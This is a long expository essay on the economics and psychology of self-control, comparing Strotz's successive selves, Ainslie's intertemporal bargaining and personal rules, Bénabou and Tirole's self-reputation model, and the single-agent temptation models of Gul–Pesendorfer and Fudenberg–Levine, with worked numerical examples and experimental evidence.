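Shefrin proves a general result of this kind for saving. Under hyperbolic discounting, there is a plan that every self prefers to the consistent one, with the same total spending but less spending in every period before the last. The consistent plan is therefore Pareto-inefficient, meaning that another plan would make at least one self better off and none worse off.

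Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has the same effect in the three-year example. Switching from the consistent plan of 60, 40 and 20 to a plan of 58, 38 and 24 raises the total satisfaction of the year-1 self from 7.44 to 7.47 and that of the year-2 self from 5.19 to 5.23. The year-3 self has more to spend. The year-2 self gives up only 2 of the 4 units that year 3 gains, because the year-1 self gives up the other 2.

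But the selves cannot make this exchange. If the year-1 self saves 2 more, the year-2 self inherits 62 and spends two-thirds of it, about 41, instead of 38. Each would spend a little less if it could be sure the other would too, but neither can make its saving conditional on what the other does.

The same trap appears if the woman has to choose repeatedly between 60 now and 100 a day later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, and suppose n more choices will follow the present one. The current self values the whole series at 50 + 50n if every self waits and at 60 + 30n if every self takes the smaller reward. With one choice still to come, the totals are 100 and 90, and with ten they are 550 and 360. Any self with at least one successor therefore prefers that every self wait.

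Yet if later selves will do the same thing whatever she does today, taking the 60 always gains her 10. The last self takes it because nothing follows. The second-to-last self knows this, has nothing to gain by waiting, and takes it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier self, back to the first. Only the last self has no reason to regret the result, since it would lose 10 if everyone waited.

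In 1976 Peter Hammond gave an example in which foresight makes a person's choices look incoherent. Suppose someone would rather go to a party and have one drink than stay at home, but would rather stay at home than go and have many. Once at the party, she will prefer many drinks to one, and one to being at home. A sophisticated person foresees this and stays at home, although both before the party and at it she would prefer having one drink there to being at home. But if the host has only enough wine for one drink each, she goes.

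So removing an option she was never going to choose changes her choice. No one with a single fixed ranking of the three evenings would behave like this, and Hammond concluded that a sophisticated person's choices do not follow any underlying order of preference.

### Trust and distrust between selves

The same preferences may allow more than one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which each self does the best it can given what the others will do. Suppose the woman invited to the party will be indifferent, once there, between one drink and many. She should go if she expects her later self to respect her earlier wishes, and stay at home if she expects the worst. Ludwig von Auer, whose work Shefrin summarises, examined several rules for resolving such ties and found that both policies are consistent with equilibrium.

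Larger differences can arise when the choices have no known end. Suppose the woman faces the choice between 60 and 100 every day indefinitely, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. If each self expects all later selves to take the 60 whatever it does, its best response is to take the 60 too, and the series is worth 330 to her today. Now suppose instead that each self waits if every earlier self has waited, and otherwise takes the 60. Waiting is then worth 450 to her today, and taking the 60 reduces the value of the series to 330. Both patterns are equilibria, and she may be in either.

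Economists often exclude the trusting equilibrium by assuming that each self responds only to its present circumstances, such as how much money it has, and ignores what earlier selves did. This makes the models easier to solve, but it also removes one way people might control themselves without outside help. Maxted acknowledges that without this assumption, personal rules could restrain spending as a hard borrowing limit does.

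Selves can fail to cooperate even if their preferences never conflict. In *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post from the MATS research programme, the selves discount exponentially and share a single measure of reward. Each knows what earlier selves have done and has beliefs about what later ones will do. Its example is Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working and would get more done if he went to bed early. But he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even after a good night's sleep, so he stays up late.

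Suppose a writer gets 2 units a day from a punishing routine and could get 3 from a gentler one, with a daily discount factor of δ = 0.9. She believes that if she ever eased off, she would never write again. Given that belief, keeping to the punishing routine is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while easing off is worth 3 today and nothing afterwards. So she and every later self with the same belief keep to the punishing routine. None of them finds out whether the belief is true, although the gentler routine, if it lasted, would be worth 30 to each of them.

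But her fear depends on a threat she would have no reason to carry out. If she eased off on Monday, she could still gain 3 by writing on Tuesday. Game theorists usually require strategies to remain sensible after any earlier move, including an unexpected one, and hers do not. The post acknowledges this problem and points out that real people do sometimes punish when it no longer benefits them. It suggests that an agent whose identity was one of complete self-distrust might carry out the threat, but this is conjecture. Distrust holds up much better in the series of choices between 60 and 100, where a self that expects all later selves to take the smaller reward does best by taking it too.

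### Doing without an inner ruler

This approach is attractive because it assumes so little. A single bias, combined with different expectations, produces delay, haste and a demand for commitment. The sophisticated woman writes her report in week 2 without any part of her overruling another. Because there is no planner, theorists don't have to explain why a planner's preferences should count for more. The person at any given time is the self choosing then, and any order in her life comes from each self's predictions about the next.

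This gives an outsider little basis for deciding what to do. Suppose a friend is looking after her coupon, and she asks for it in week 1 to see the worst film. He can justifiably refuse if he is sure he can keep it until week 4, since all of her selves prefer the best film to the worst one. But in week 3 she will ask again, because by then she would rather see a film worth 8 now than wait for one worth 13. He can't decide how to answer her then from the selves' agreement that the best film beats the worst one, and no self has the authority to settle the question.

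Shefrin objects mainly to how much reasoning the theory requires. In the theory, each self effortlessly solves a difficult problem about all of its successors. He thinks people mostly follow simple rules instead, and he cites evidence that most cannot carry out complex planning over time.

The history of the theory gives him some support. Strotz published the wrong solution in 1956. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari described a case in which they thought no equilibrium existed. Steven Goldman disputed their example and proved in 1980 that an equilibrium exists under very general conditions. If specialists needed 24 years to get this far, ordinary savers are unlikely to work it out themselves. The objection is weaker in the report example, where the sophisticated person makes only three comparisons and could learn the answer from a few missed films.

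Strotz supposed that most of us are born with preferences that reverse, and that parents and social pressure, rather than calculation, teach us to plan as if we discounted at a constant rate. He thought this training changed some people's tastes, while in others the original preferences survived and occasionally broke out in "splurges, binges, and extravagances".

This is a more believable picture of a thrifty person, and it is close to Shefrin's own view that thrift comes mostly from habit. But it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which each self does what it currently prefers. A self that keeps to its childhood training while still preferring to spend the money is following a rule, and nothing in Strotz's equations explains why it would.

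## Willpower as a bargain between present and future motives

Someone who saves because her parents taught her to, but would still prefer to spend, needs a reason to save that matters when she is tempted. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, argues that her expectations about her own future behavior can supply that reason. For example, a piece of chocolate adds no detectable weight to a dieter, but eating it makes her less sure that she will keep to her diet, and losing that prospect may matter more to her than the chocolate. Ainslie has worked on this idea since the 1970s and calls his theory picoeconomics. It describes competition among motives within one person and does not include a planner.

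### How rewards create interests

Ainslie defines a reward as anything that makes a person more likely to repeat the thought or action that came before it. Behaviours compete for her limited time and attention, and at each moment the one with the greatest expected discounted reward wins. She eventually stops considering behaviours that never win.

Under exponential discounting, a drinker who preferred sobriety to whiskey would prefer it at every hour, so most inner conflicts would end with one motive prevailing for good. Under hyperbolic discounting, he can prefer sobriety every morning and whiskey every evening, so both motives survive. In Ainslie's theory, an interest is the set of behaviours that a particular reward has selected and sustains. The drinker's interest in sobriety may include pouring the bottle away at breakfast, and his interest in whiskey may include thinking of reasons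 to make an exception tonight.

One of an animal's interests can block another without insight or a higher faculty that judges between them. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons could peck a red key to get a little food soon, or leave it alone and get more food later. Some learned to peck a green key beforehand, although its only effect was to stop the red key from appearing.

In this theory, "planner" and "doer" are also relative terms. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, imagines a person who values good long-term relationships and is tempted to take revenge on a rival. She has to control the impulse to take revenge for the sake of those relationships. But successful revenge takes patience, so while pursuing it she has to control the urge to act too soon or to panic halfway through. The motive for revenge is therefore a doer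 relative to her interest in good relationships, but a planner relative to the urge to panic. This is hard to reconcile with any model that gives planners and doers different abilities or places them in different parts of the brain.

### What a series of choices is worth

A person who prefers a reward of 60 now to one of 100 tomorrow may still prefer a long series of 100s to a long series of 60s. Ainslie bases his account of willpower on this possibility. Bundling means valuing a choice as one of a series of choices that will all go the same way.

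Take the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day, and let her choice between 60 now and 100 a day later come round every week. Today's 60 beats today's 100 by 60 to 50, but the 100 is ahead by 11.1 to 7.5 next week and by a shrinking margin in every week after that. Adding up the weeks gives these totals:

| Weekly choices in the bundle | Always taking the 60 | Always waiting for the 100 |
|---|---|---|
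| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| 6 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| 7 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| 52 | 96.9 | 109.0 |

Waiting becomes the better option only when she bundles seven choices, because it takes the gains from six later weeks to make up for the 10 units she gives up today.

Bundling has no such effect on an exponential discounter, because the ratio between her values for the two rewards is the same in every later pair as in today's. If δ is 0.5 per day, the ratio of the totals stays at six to five however many weeks she adds.

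Ainslie argues that under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the values of future rewards add up to too little to support willpower. He compares four rewards of size 10, spaced ten time units apart, with the first ten time units away. He sets the hyperbolic and exponential curves so that the first reward has a present value of 1. The four rewards are then worth 2.15 together under hyperbolic discounting and 1.11 under exponential discounting. Values on the long-run part of a quasi-hyperbolic curve add up in the same way as exponential ones. With ten rewards, the hyperbolic total rises to 3.08, while the exponential total is still 1.11.

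But this comparison assumes very steep long-run discounting (a low δ). With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a series of two choices is enough to make waiting worth more. Ainslie concedes that reversals can happen when a person's long-run discounting is shallow, but in the weekly example it need not be very shallow. With β = 0.5, a long enough series favours waiting whenever δ is above about 0.904 per day. A δ of 0.904 would by itself remove 95% of a reward's value over a month. Almost nobody is that impatient about the distant future, so bundling can work under quasi-hyperbolic discounting at any believable long-run rate.

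Ainslie also argues from how patience develops. He says that people are born with steep discount curves, so an adult's shallow δ is itself a result of self-control and can't be used to explain it. However steep a hyperbolic discounter's curve, a long enough series of larger rewards will be worth more to her than the smaller ones, because the total value of the series has no upper limit. This is an advantage in explaining how a child becomes patient, but it gives much less reason to reject the quasi-hyperbolic curve for an adult who already plans sensibly for next year.

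### Why today's choice counts

Bundling alone does not explain why anyone would wait. The woman can do better than either column of the table by taking the 60 today and planning to wait every week after that. With seven choices, this plan is worth 90.0 to her, compared with 80.0 for waiting every time. A plan that exempts today is always worth more, so she has a reason to wait now only if her later rewards depend on what she does today.

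In Ainslie's theory, her own predictions do this. She can't be certain how she will choose next week, but her choice this week is good evidence. If she takes the 60, she will expect to take it again, and the hundreds she was counting on become less likely. A personal rule is a policy she imposes on herself and keeps because she sees each breach as a sign that she will break it again. Intertemporal bargaining is the process in which her present motives cooperate with her expected future ones because she treats each choice as a precedent.

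Today's choice has to set a strong precedent for the later ones. In the seven-week series, waiting in all six later weeks is worth 10.7 units more to her today than taking the 60 each time, but waiting today loses her 10 units. She therefore has reason to wait only if a breach today would be at least about 94% certain to lead her to take the 60 in every later week. With a year of weekly choices, waiting in all the later weeks is worth 22.1 units more, and she has reason to wait if a breach would raise the risk of taking the 60 every time by at least 45 percentage points. Rules should be easier to keep when people expect to face the same temptation for a long time.

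The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a later self cannot punish an earlier one for cheating, as two people can when they play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. By next week, this week's self has already enjoyed its reward.

In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie (2003) accepts that literal retaliation is impossible but argues that the bargain can work without it. He asked a conference audience to imagine a game in which he would go along the rows and each person would say "cooperate" or "defect". A defector would get one euro, while a cooperator would get ten cents and so would everyone else in the room. He would stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. Each person plays only once, so nobody has a reason to punish anyone. A cooperator gives up 90 cents, but she gains overall if her example leads more than nine later players to cooperate who would otherwise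 have defected. If she defects and they follow her, she loses their ten-cent contributions just as if they had punished her.

George Ainslie and John Monterosso used a thought experiment to examine whether a choice influences later choices or only reveals what the person was going to do anyway. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on, whether or not she smokes this one, she has no reason to refuse it. The same is true if the angel says that she will never smoke after today, whatever she does now. Refusing seems worthwhile only while her future smoking is in doubt. Since one cigarette does the same physical harm in each case, Ainslie concludes that it matters to her as a precedent.

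The example makes it very plausible that people care about precedents, but it doesn't show that they are right to, because the smoker could be mistaken about what one cigarette will lead to. Ainslie's answer is that after a breach, next week's self expects less restraint from the selves that follow, so it has less to lose by taking the 60. This effect depends on what each self believes about later selves. As in the endless series of choices between 60 and 100, trust and distrust can both sustain themselves, and Ainslie's theory does not predict which one a person will begin with.

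### Exceptions, bright lines and lapses

A person who keeps a rule because breaking it would predict further lapses has a strong incentive to find exceptions that wouldn't. An alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve would not affect the rest of the year. But she could say the same of her birthday, someone else's birthday, or Saturdays. The best exceptions are rare and easy to recognise, such as overeating at Thanksgiving. Ainslie thinks much human temptation depends more on whether a person can find such an excuse than on how near the reward is. Alcohol and cigarettes are usually within easy reach, and people resist them for hours until they think of a reason why this occasion doesn't count.

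Some rules are easier to keep because they follow a bright line, a boundary that a person is likely to keep moving once she has moved it. There is a bright line between drinking some alcohol and drinking none. A dieter has no such line, because she has to eat something and could always replace one diet with another. According to figures Ainslie cites, most smokers eventually quit for good, as do about half of alcoholics, but only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off in the long term. These figures fit the bright-line explanation but are suggestive at best, since hunger differs from a craving for nicotine in many other ways.

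People can also strengthen a rule by making more depend on it. Ainslie contrasts two vegetarians. One avoids meat to conserve the earth's resources and can eat a sausage without much damage to her plans. The other believes that animals are fellow souls and that eating them is murder, so a sausage would make her doubt her own character. She is much less likely to break her rule from day to day, and she may come to feel disgust at meat instead of temptation. But if she eats some, she has to either think much worse of herself or persuade herself that it didn't count.

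This dependence on expectations explains why one lapse can undo a long effort. When a recovering addict gives in, she loses much of her confidence that she can resist next time, which was her main reason for resisting. In a 1977 experiment by Stephen Maisto and colleagues, craving followed the belief that one had drunk alcohol rather than the alcohol itself, although many alcoholics believe that a single drink sets off an irresistible craving for biological reasons. Monterosso, Ainslie and others found that cooperation between people is similarly fragile. When they gave players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma false reports of their partners' moves, reported defections did lasting damage to cooperation that later reports of cooperation could not fully repair.

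Ainslie's theory also gives a reason for Shefrin's entry fee on closed mental accounts. A person who opens such an account loses some confidence that she will keep it closed in the future, and without that confidence she has little reason left to hold back.

The same feedback may produce sudden cravings. Ainslie notes that the dessert cart is most dangerous to people who only weakly intend to skip dessert. Someone who always has dessert expects it, and her appetite rises gradually. Someone who never has it stops getting hungry for it. Someone with a weak intention to skip it sees the cart and thinks she might give in. That thought makes her hungrier, which makes her more likely to give in.

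After repeated failures, a person may protect her other rules by giving up in one area. She decides, for example, that she has to smoke after meals or that she can't speak in public. She stops expecting willpower to work there, so further failures no longer count against it. Something that began as a choice can then come to feel like a symptom.

### A reputation with oneself

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published a formal model of personal rules in 2004 that derives most of Ainslie's conclusions from quasi-hyperbolic discounting. In their model, people do not know exactly how strong their will is and learn about it from their own behavior, so a lapse damages their reputation with themselves.

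In a simplified example, a woman thinks it equally likely that she is strong-willed and holds out 90% of the time, or weak-willed and holds out 30% of the time. She therefore gives herself a 60% chance of holding out. If she does, her estimate of the probability that she is strong-willed rises to 75%, and her estimated chance of holding out next time also rises to 75%. If she gives in, the two figures are 12.5% and 37.5%.

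So a success raises her forecast by 15 points and a lapse lowers it by 22.5. A lapse changes the forecast more than a success does whenever she had expected to hold out more often than not, and the gap widens as her reputation improves. The Victorian psychologist Alexander Bain had observed that one lapse undoes many successes, and here that imbalance follows from ordinary reasoning about evidence.

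Her reputation can be worth protecting even in a short series of choices. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, she values the delayed 100 at 50 today, so she gains 10 by taking the 60 now. Each later choice is worth 50 to her now if she will wait and 30 if she won't. If her later selves behave as she forecasts, waiting today raises the chance that she waits each later time by 37.5 percentage points, which is worth 7.5 per choice. Two later choices are enough to outweigh the 10 she gives up by waiting today.

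Bénabou and Tirole assume that people recall their past motives and feelings imperfectly and have to infer them from what they did. Their model depends on this assumption because a woman who remembered exactly how strong each past urge was, and why she resisted it or gave in, would already know how strong her will is. One more choice would then tell her very little.

Ainslie considers Bénabou and Tirole's assumption of imperfect memory unnecessary. In his theory, a person can remember everything and still be uncertain what she will choose, because her choice depends on her prediction and her prediction depends on her choice. A small change in how she sees the situation may then change her choice. Yet Bénabou and Tirole explain more clearly why a choice is evidence. Their model also weakens Ainslie's case for the hyperbolic curve, since most of his conclusions follow from it without one.

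### Experiments on bundling

The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on university students in 2001. They used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger sum a week later. Some students then made five separate choices between the two sums, one each week. Others chose once for all five weeks. Both groups would receive the money at the same times, but a much larger proportion of those who chose once waited for the larger sums. A version with slices of pizza produced the same pattern, and Ainslie reports that the effect was even greater. Choices about food are also better evidence of patience than choices between sums of money.

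A third group chose separately each week, but the experimenters first told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Their patience fell between that of the other two groups. This group provides the study's closest test of personal rules, because these students were free to choose differently later. But they may have taken the remark as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

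Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2010 with students, half of whom were smokers. The students chose between a smaller sum in one day and a larger sum in ten days, in a series of four choices two weeks apart. The smokers became more patient when they had to choose for the whole series at once, and also when they heard the suggestion about precedent. The non-smokers did not change. Ainslie suggests that they were already guarding against impulsiveness, which may be right but is an explanation after the fact.

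Animals provide a cleaner test of the arithmetic, since they can't pick up on hints. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) gave eight rats a choice between a lever that delivered sugar water immediately and one that delivered it after three seconds. Depending on the condition, each press brought either one delivery or three in a row of the kind the rat had chosen. They looked for the amount of immediate sugar water that the rats liked as much as a standard delayed amount. The rats chose the delayed reward more often when each press brought three deliveries, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. After 36 sessions with bundled rewards, they also tended to be more patient when the rewards came singly again, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The experiment shows that bundling can increase patience, but it didn't test whether rats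 treat one choice as a precedent for later ones, because a single press settled all three deliveries.

Thinking about a series of choices can also weaken restraint. Some consumer researchers propose that a person is more likely to choose a tasty, unhealthy breakfast if she sees today's choice as one of several she will make over the next few days. She is then following the plan worth 90.0 in the earlier example, in which she makes an exception today and behaves well afterwards. This proposal fits Ainslie's theory, in which thinking about a series helps only someone who takes today's choice as evidence about the rest. But it also means that reminding people of future choices won't reliably make them more patient.

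The psychologists Adam Bulley and Daniel Schacter object that the theory is hard to disprove. It can explain restraint by a personal rule, indulgence by a loophole in the rule, and total failure by the collapse of a person's confidence in it. Ainslie admits that direct evidence is hard to get, because a person's predictions about herself can shift from one moment to the next. He relies instead on thought experiments and on how many familiar patterns the theory explains. In one experiment that tried to make self-prediction visible, two hundred adults did long, boring tasks a week apart and said in advance how much they intended to do and how much they expected to do. They showed little awareness that their first performance would help predict their second. Ainslie replied that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not see their intentions as resolutions.

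The reply is reasonable, but it illustrates the problem that some parts of the theory have much less support than others. Bundling is easy to test and has done fairly well in tests. There is much less evidence that people treat ordinary choices as precedents. That claim would be hard to defend if people who sincerely believed that today's choice didn't predict their later ones resisted temptation just as often as everyone else.

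Don Ross, a philosopher and economist who has adopted much of Ainslie's model, thinks that Ainslie gives discounting too much weight in explaining resolve. When researchers fit curves to individual adults' financial choices, exponential discounting fits about half of the adults better than hyperbolic discounting does. Ainslie thinks these adults were presumably hyperbolic discounters as children and have learned to compensate. If so, an adult who discounts exponentially is not evidence against his view, and the evidence for an inborn curve has to come from children and animals. But Bénabou and Tirole's model shows that people have something to bargain about whatever the exact shape of the curve, as long as immediate rewards carry some extra weight.

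### Resolve, suppression and habit

For many years Ainslie used "willpower" to mean only intertemporal bargaining. Since 2021 he has called this bargaining "resolve" and distinguished it from suppression and habit. A person using resolve adds the value of later rewards to the present choice, whereas a person using suppression avoids thinking about the temptation and so never compares it with her plan. Ainslie compares these to two ways a party in a legislature can save an unpopular bill. Resolve is like attaching the bill to a larger and more popular one, and suppression is like refusing to let opponents speak while the party holds the floor.

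Suppression is useful over short periods. A person about to jump over a puddle suppresses second thoughts so that she doesn't jump half-heartedly. Four-year-olds in Walter Mischel's experiments tried to wait for a better treat by turning their attention away from the marshmallow in front of them. But the temptation eventually comes back to mind, and suppression does not make the better reward more valuable. Ainslie also thinks suppression takes effort because it keeps attention away from more interesting things. He thinks it works alongside resolve, since it can get a person through a difficult minute while resolve gives her a lasting reason to hold out.

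On this view, resolve can be almost effortless if a person is confident of it. Reuven Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath had little urge to smoke that day, although they had strong urges on other days. They found the same with flight attendants during flights. Ainslie expects resolve to become stressful when a fairly good excuse is available, because the person has to argue her case and risks fooling herself.

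The philosophers Olivier Massin and Bastien Gauchot disagree, holding that resolve is always effortful. The example of the Sabbath smokers does not settle the matter. If they feel no urge to smoke, they may not be exercising resolve, just as someone who is not afraid is not exercising courage. Ainslie criticises other theories for leaving out cases where someone faces a temptation directly and still turns it down, but his best examples of effortless resolve involve hardly any temptation. Perhaps the smokers made the effort earlier, when they established the rule, and now benefit from it.

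Shefrin credits habit with much of a prudent person's good behaviour. Ainslie distinguishes habits that are only routines from those that depend on personal rules. A person can change a routine, such as putting on clothes in a certain order, whenever she has a reason. But if she has a habit of running every morning, she needs an excuse to skip a day and feels a rush of pleasure when a storm provides one, and a few days missed without an excuse can end the habit. Ainslie concludes that she is still following a personal rule, even if she no longer thinks about it. Thrift is probably a mixture of routines and rules. Someone who never thinks about her pension contributions has a routine, while someone who feels uneasy about taking $50 from her savings is keeping a rule.

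### What strong rules cost

A person who gains so much by keeping rules may keep too many, or keep them too strictly. The most general of the four side effects Ainslie describes is that a choice may come to matter more as a test of whether she keeps her rules than for what it brings. A dieter at a good restaurant may think so much about whether each dish is allowed that she hardly tastes the food. Her choices also become rigid, because she can't adapt to an unusual evening without asking how an exception would affect the rule.

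The more a person relies on her record of keeping a rule, the more hope she loses when she lapses, which makes another lapse more likely. She also has an incentive not to notice her lapses. A drinker who avoids counting her glasses can go on believing that she is keeping to her limit, so a strong rule may leave her knowing less about her own behaviour than she would without it.

The remaining side effect is that explicit criteria tend to replace subtle ones, even when they fit the person's purpose less well, because they give clearer evidence of whether a rule has been broken. "Eat sensibly" is good advice, but it is easier to tell when one has broken a limit of 1,500 calories. Ainslie connects these patterns with miserliness, anorexia nervosa and obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, a condition marked by excessive orderliness and control. A miser's rule against spending may have begun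 as protection against waste, but he keeps it long after he has plenty of money because any exception still looks like the start of ruin.

The planner in Shefrin and Thaler's model stops adding guilt when further guilt would do more harm than good. Ainslie's theory has no such limit. A person who fears her impulses may avoid situations that are only close to temptation, then count entering them as a lapse, and so keep extending the rule. Ainslie therefore denies that keeping personal rules is always rational, if rationality means getting the most reward over time. It may be wiser to lock the money away or ask friends for help, since these methods do not turn every purchase into a test of character.

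### A self without a governor

Ainslie holds that the will develops out of a person's competing interests, whereas many writers have treated it as a separate faculty that steers among them. In his account, interests that take account of later temptations obtain more reward than those that don't, so foresight and rules develop by trial and error. The result is "a will without an organ, serving a self without a seat". Competition among interests determines what the person does at any moment, and no separate part of the person controls the outcome.

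The friend holding both of her rewards therefore has no inner authority to consult. Her interest in the larger reward was dominant last week, and another interest is dominant now. He might side with the more far-sighted interest, but Ainslie warns that a far-sighted interest, such as a miser's, is not necessarily wise.

If the choice will come up every week, a personal rule is a better guide for the friend than the woman's preference last week. With seven or more choices in the series, she prefers getting 100 every time to getting 60 every time, even while she is asking for the 60, so he can remind her of something she wants now. But she would most like to take the 60 today and the 100 every time afterwards, and she can have both if today really is an exception. He might therefore ask whether she would accept the same excuse next week. If she says no, he has some reason to hold her to the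 rule. If she says yes, she is changing the rule, and no part of her has the standing to forbid it.

Refusing her would also keep her from learning whether she would have waited on her own. If she waits only because he kept the 60 from her, she will have no more confidence in her rule next week than she has today.

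## One agent who pays to resist temptation or keeps to a plan

Ainslie's account has no inner ruler, but it still divides a person into many interests. Some theorists think this division is unnecessary too. Resisting temptation may just be unpleasant, like waiting in the cold. Someone with a single, stable set of preferences would then have an ordinary reason to avoid temptation, and she would pay to avoid it even if she were sure she could resist. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a theory of self-control on this idea. Several philosophers instead think that planning unifies a person. On their view, someone who makes a plan can have reason to keep it even when she would rather not.

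### A menu made worse by a burger

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but knows that she will crave the hamburger at noon. In the morning she chooses a restaurant, and with it a menu. At noon she chooses a meal. Standard theory values a menu by its best item alone. Gul and Pesendorfer drop that assumption and describe the person with two functions. The commitment utility u ranks meals as she would if she could have only one of them. The temptation utility v measures how strongly each meal tempts her. A menu A is then worth

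U(A) = max(u + v) − max(v)

where each maximum is over the items on the menu. She eats the meal with the highest u + v. If a different meal has a higher v, the difference in v is her cost of self-control.

Let salad have u = 10 and v = 0, and let a burger have u = 4 and v = 5.

| Menu | She eats | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 10 | 0 | 10 |
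| Burger only | Burger | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Both | Salad | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When the menu has both the salad and the burger, she eats the salad, but the menu is worth only 5 to her, compared with 10 if the restaurant served only salad. She would therefore give up as much as 5 units to remove a burger that she is not going to order. If the burger's v were 8, its u + v would be 12, higher than the salad's, so she would eat it. The menu would then be worth 4 to her, and removing the burger would be worth 6.

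Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts that a person may pay to remove a tempting option even when she expects to resist it, whereas Strotz's sophisticated consumer pays to remove an option only if she expects to choose it. *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* (Ahn, Iijima and Sarver, 2020) cites a 2018 experiment in which Séverine Toussaert recorded both how people ranked menus and what they later chose, and found evidence for Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

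The formula rests on four assumptions about how a person ranks menus, three of them adapted from the usual axioms of expected utility. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if one menu is at least as good as another, the two combined are no better than the first and no worse than the second. The values of 10, 5 and 4 in the table satisfy it. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking satisfies all four assumptions exactly when their formula can represent it. A person with one consistent ranking can therefore wish to remove options, so the wish by itself is not evidence of a second self.

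*Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) extends this to preference reversals by treating an immediate reward as a temptation and a delayed one as harmless. Suppose the woman is choosing between 60 on one day and 100 the next, u equals the size of the reward, and the 60 has a v of 60 when it is available immediately. A week ahead, neither reward tempts her and she picks the 100. Once the 60 is available immediately, u + v is 120 for the 60 and 100 for the 100, so she takes the 60. Her choice reverses even though the same two functions describe her on both days. If the 60 had a v of only 30, she would wait for the 100, but she would still have given up as much as 30 to avoid the temptation.

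When v is large enough compared with u, she always gives in, and over a finite series of choices she behaves just like Strotz's consistent planner. But the two theories differ on whether removing the burger makes her better off. If she is a series of successive selves, removing it helps the morning self and harms the noon self, so it is never a clear gain. Gul and Pesendorfer model her as a single self, so she clearly gains because no other self is harmed.

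The theory assumes that the woman has only one self, so the question of which self has authority does not arise. If the theory is right, the friend who is holding both rewards has an easy decision. She asks for the 60 because turning it down is too painful while it is within reach, and she would be better off if he put it out of reach. But he cannot tell from her behaviour whether this description is correct. She would make the same choices if her preferences had really changed, and he would then be siding with an old preference against a new one.

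Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that Set Betweenness rules out plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose a woman values eating salad at 10, but at noon she will crave either cake or crisps, with equal probability, and resisting whichever she craves costs 5. A menu of salad and cake is worth 7.5 to her on average, as is a menu of salad and crisps. A menu with all three is worth only 5, because she always has something to resist. Set Betweenness does not allow a combined menu to be worse than both of its parts. Gul and Pesendorfer had noticed cases like this and excluded them to keep the model close to standard theory. The exclusion limits their formula, but the excluded cases do not require a second self, since one agent can be uncertain about what she will crave.

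The single-agent theory also allows for naivety. Ahn and colleagues distinguish the temptation a person expects from the temptation she will feel. If the woman expects the burger to have a v of 5 and it turns out to be 7, she chooses the restaurant with both dishes, thinking she will eat salad. She then orders the burger because its total of 11 exceeds the salad's 10. She valued the menu at 5 but gets 4.

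### A second self that drops out of the mathematics

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine reach a similar result from the planner–doer model. In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006), a patient long-run self plays a game against a sequence of short-run selves, each of which acts in one period and cares only about that period. All the selves enjoy the same things to the same degree and differ only in how much they care about the future. In each period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the current short-run self wants but lowers the satisfaction of both. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best.

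A player this simple is easy to predict. The long-run self can get it to take any action by accepting some loss of satisfaction, and the smallest loss that works is the cost of self-control for that action. Fudenberg and Levine prove that every equilibrium of the game matches a solution to a problem with only one decision-maker, who maximises the discounted sum over all periods of

u(a) − C(a)

where u(a) is the ordinary satisfaction from action a and C(a) is the cost of getting oneself to do it. When C is proportional to the immediate pleasure given up, the choice of a menu follows Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

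The model explains why people spend small cash windfalls. When the woman decides at the bank how much cash to withdraw, she has nothing to buy there, so restraint takes almost no effort and she withdraws only what she ought to spend. If she later wins a small sum in cash, she spends all of it, because saving part of it would require self-control on the spot. If she wins a large enough sum, saving some of it is worth the effort. If the small win went into her bank account instead, she would save most of it.

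Fudenberg and Levine prefer a convex cost of self-control, meaning that each further unit of self-control lowers utility by more than the one before. Their main evidence is a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin. People memorised a number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on their way to another room to report the number. Of those remembering seven digits, 63% chose cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. When photographs replaced the real desserts, the figures were 45% and 42%, which was not a significant difference.

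A convex cost produces this result if memory and self-control draw on the same limited capacity. Suppose the total cost is the square of the demand on that capacity. Remembering two digits uses 1 unit, remembering seven uses 3, and turning down the cake uses 2. Choosing fruit then raises the cost by 8 (from 1 to 9) for someone remembering two digits, and by 16 (from 9 to 25) for someone remembering seven. A person who values the fruit 12 more than the cake, before counting the cost of restraint, will choose fruit in the first case and cake in the second.

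Convex costs also make a different prediction about menus. Let the cost now be the square of the immediate pleasure given up:

| Food | Immediate pleasure | Overall value before cost | Value without ice cream on the menu | Value with ice cream on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 0 | 30 | 21 | 5 |
| Frozen yogurt | 3 | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Ice cream | 5 | 8 | – | 8 |

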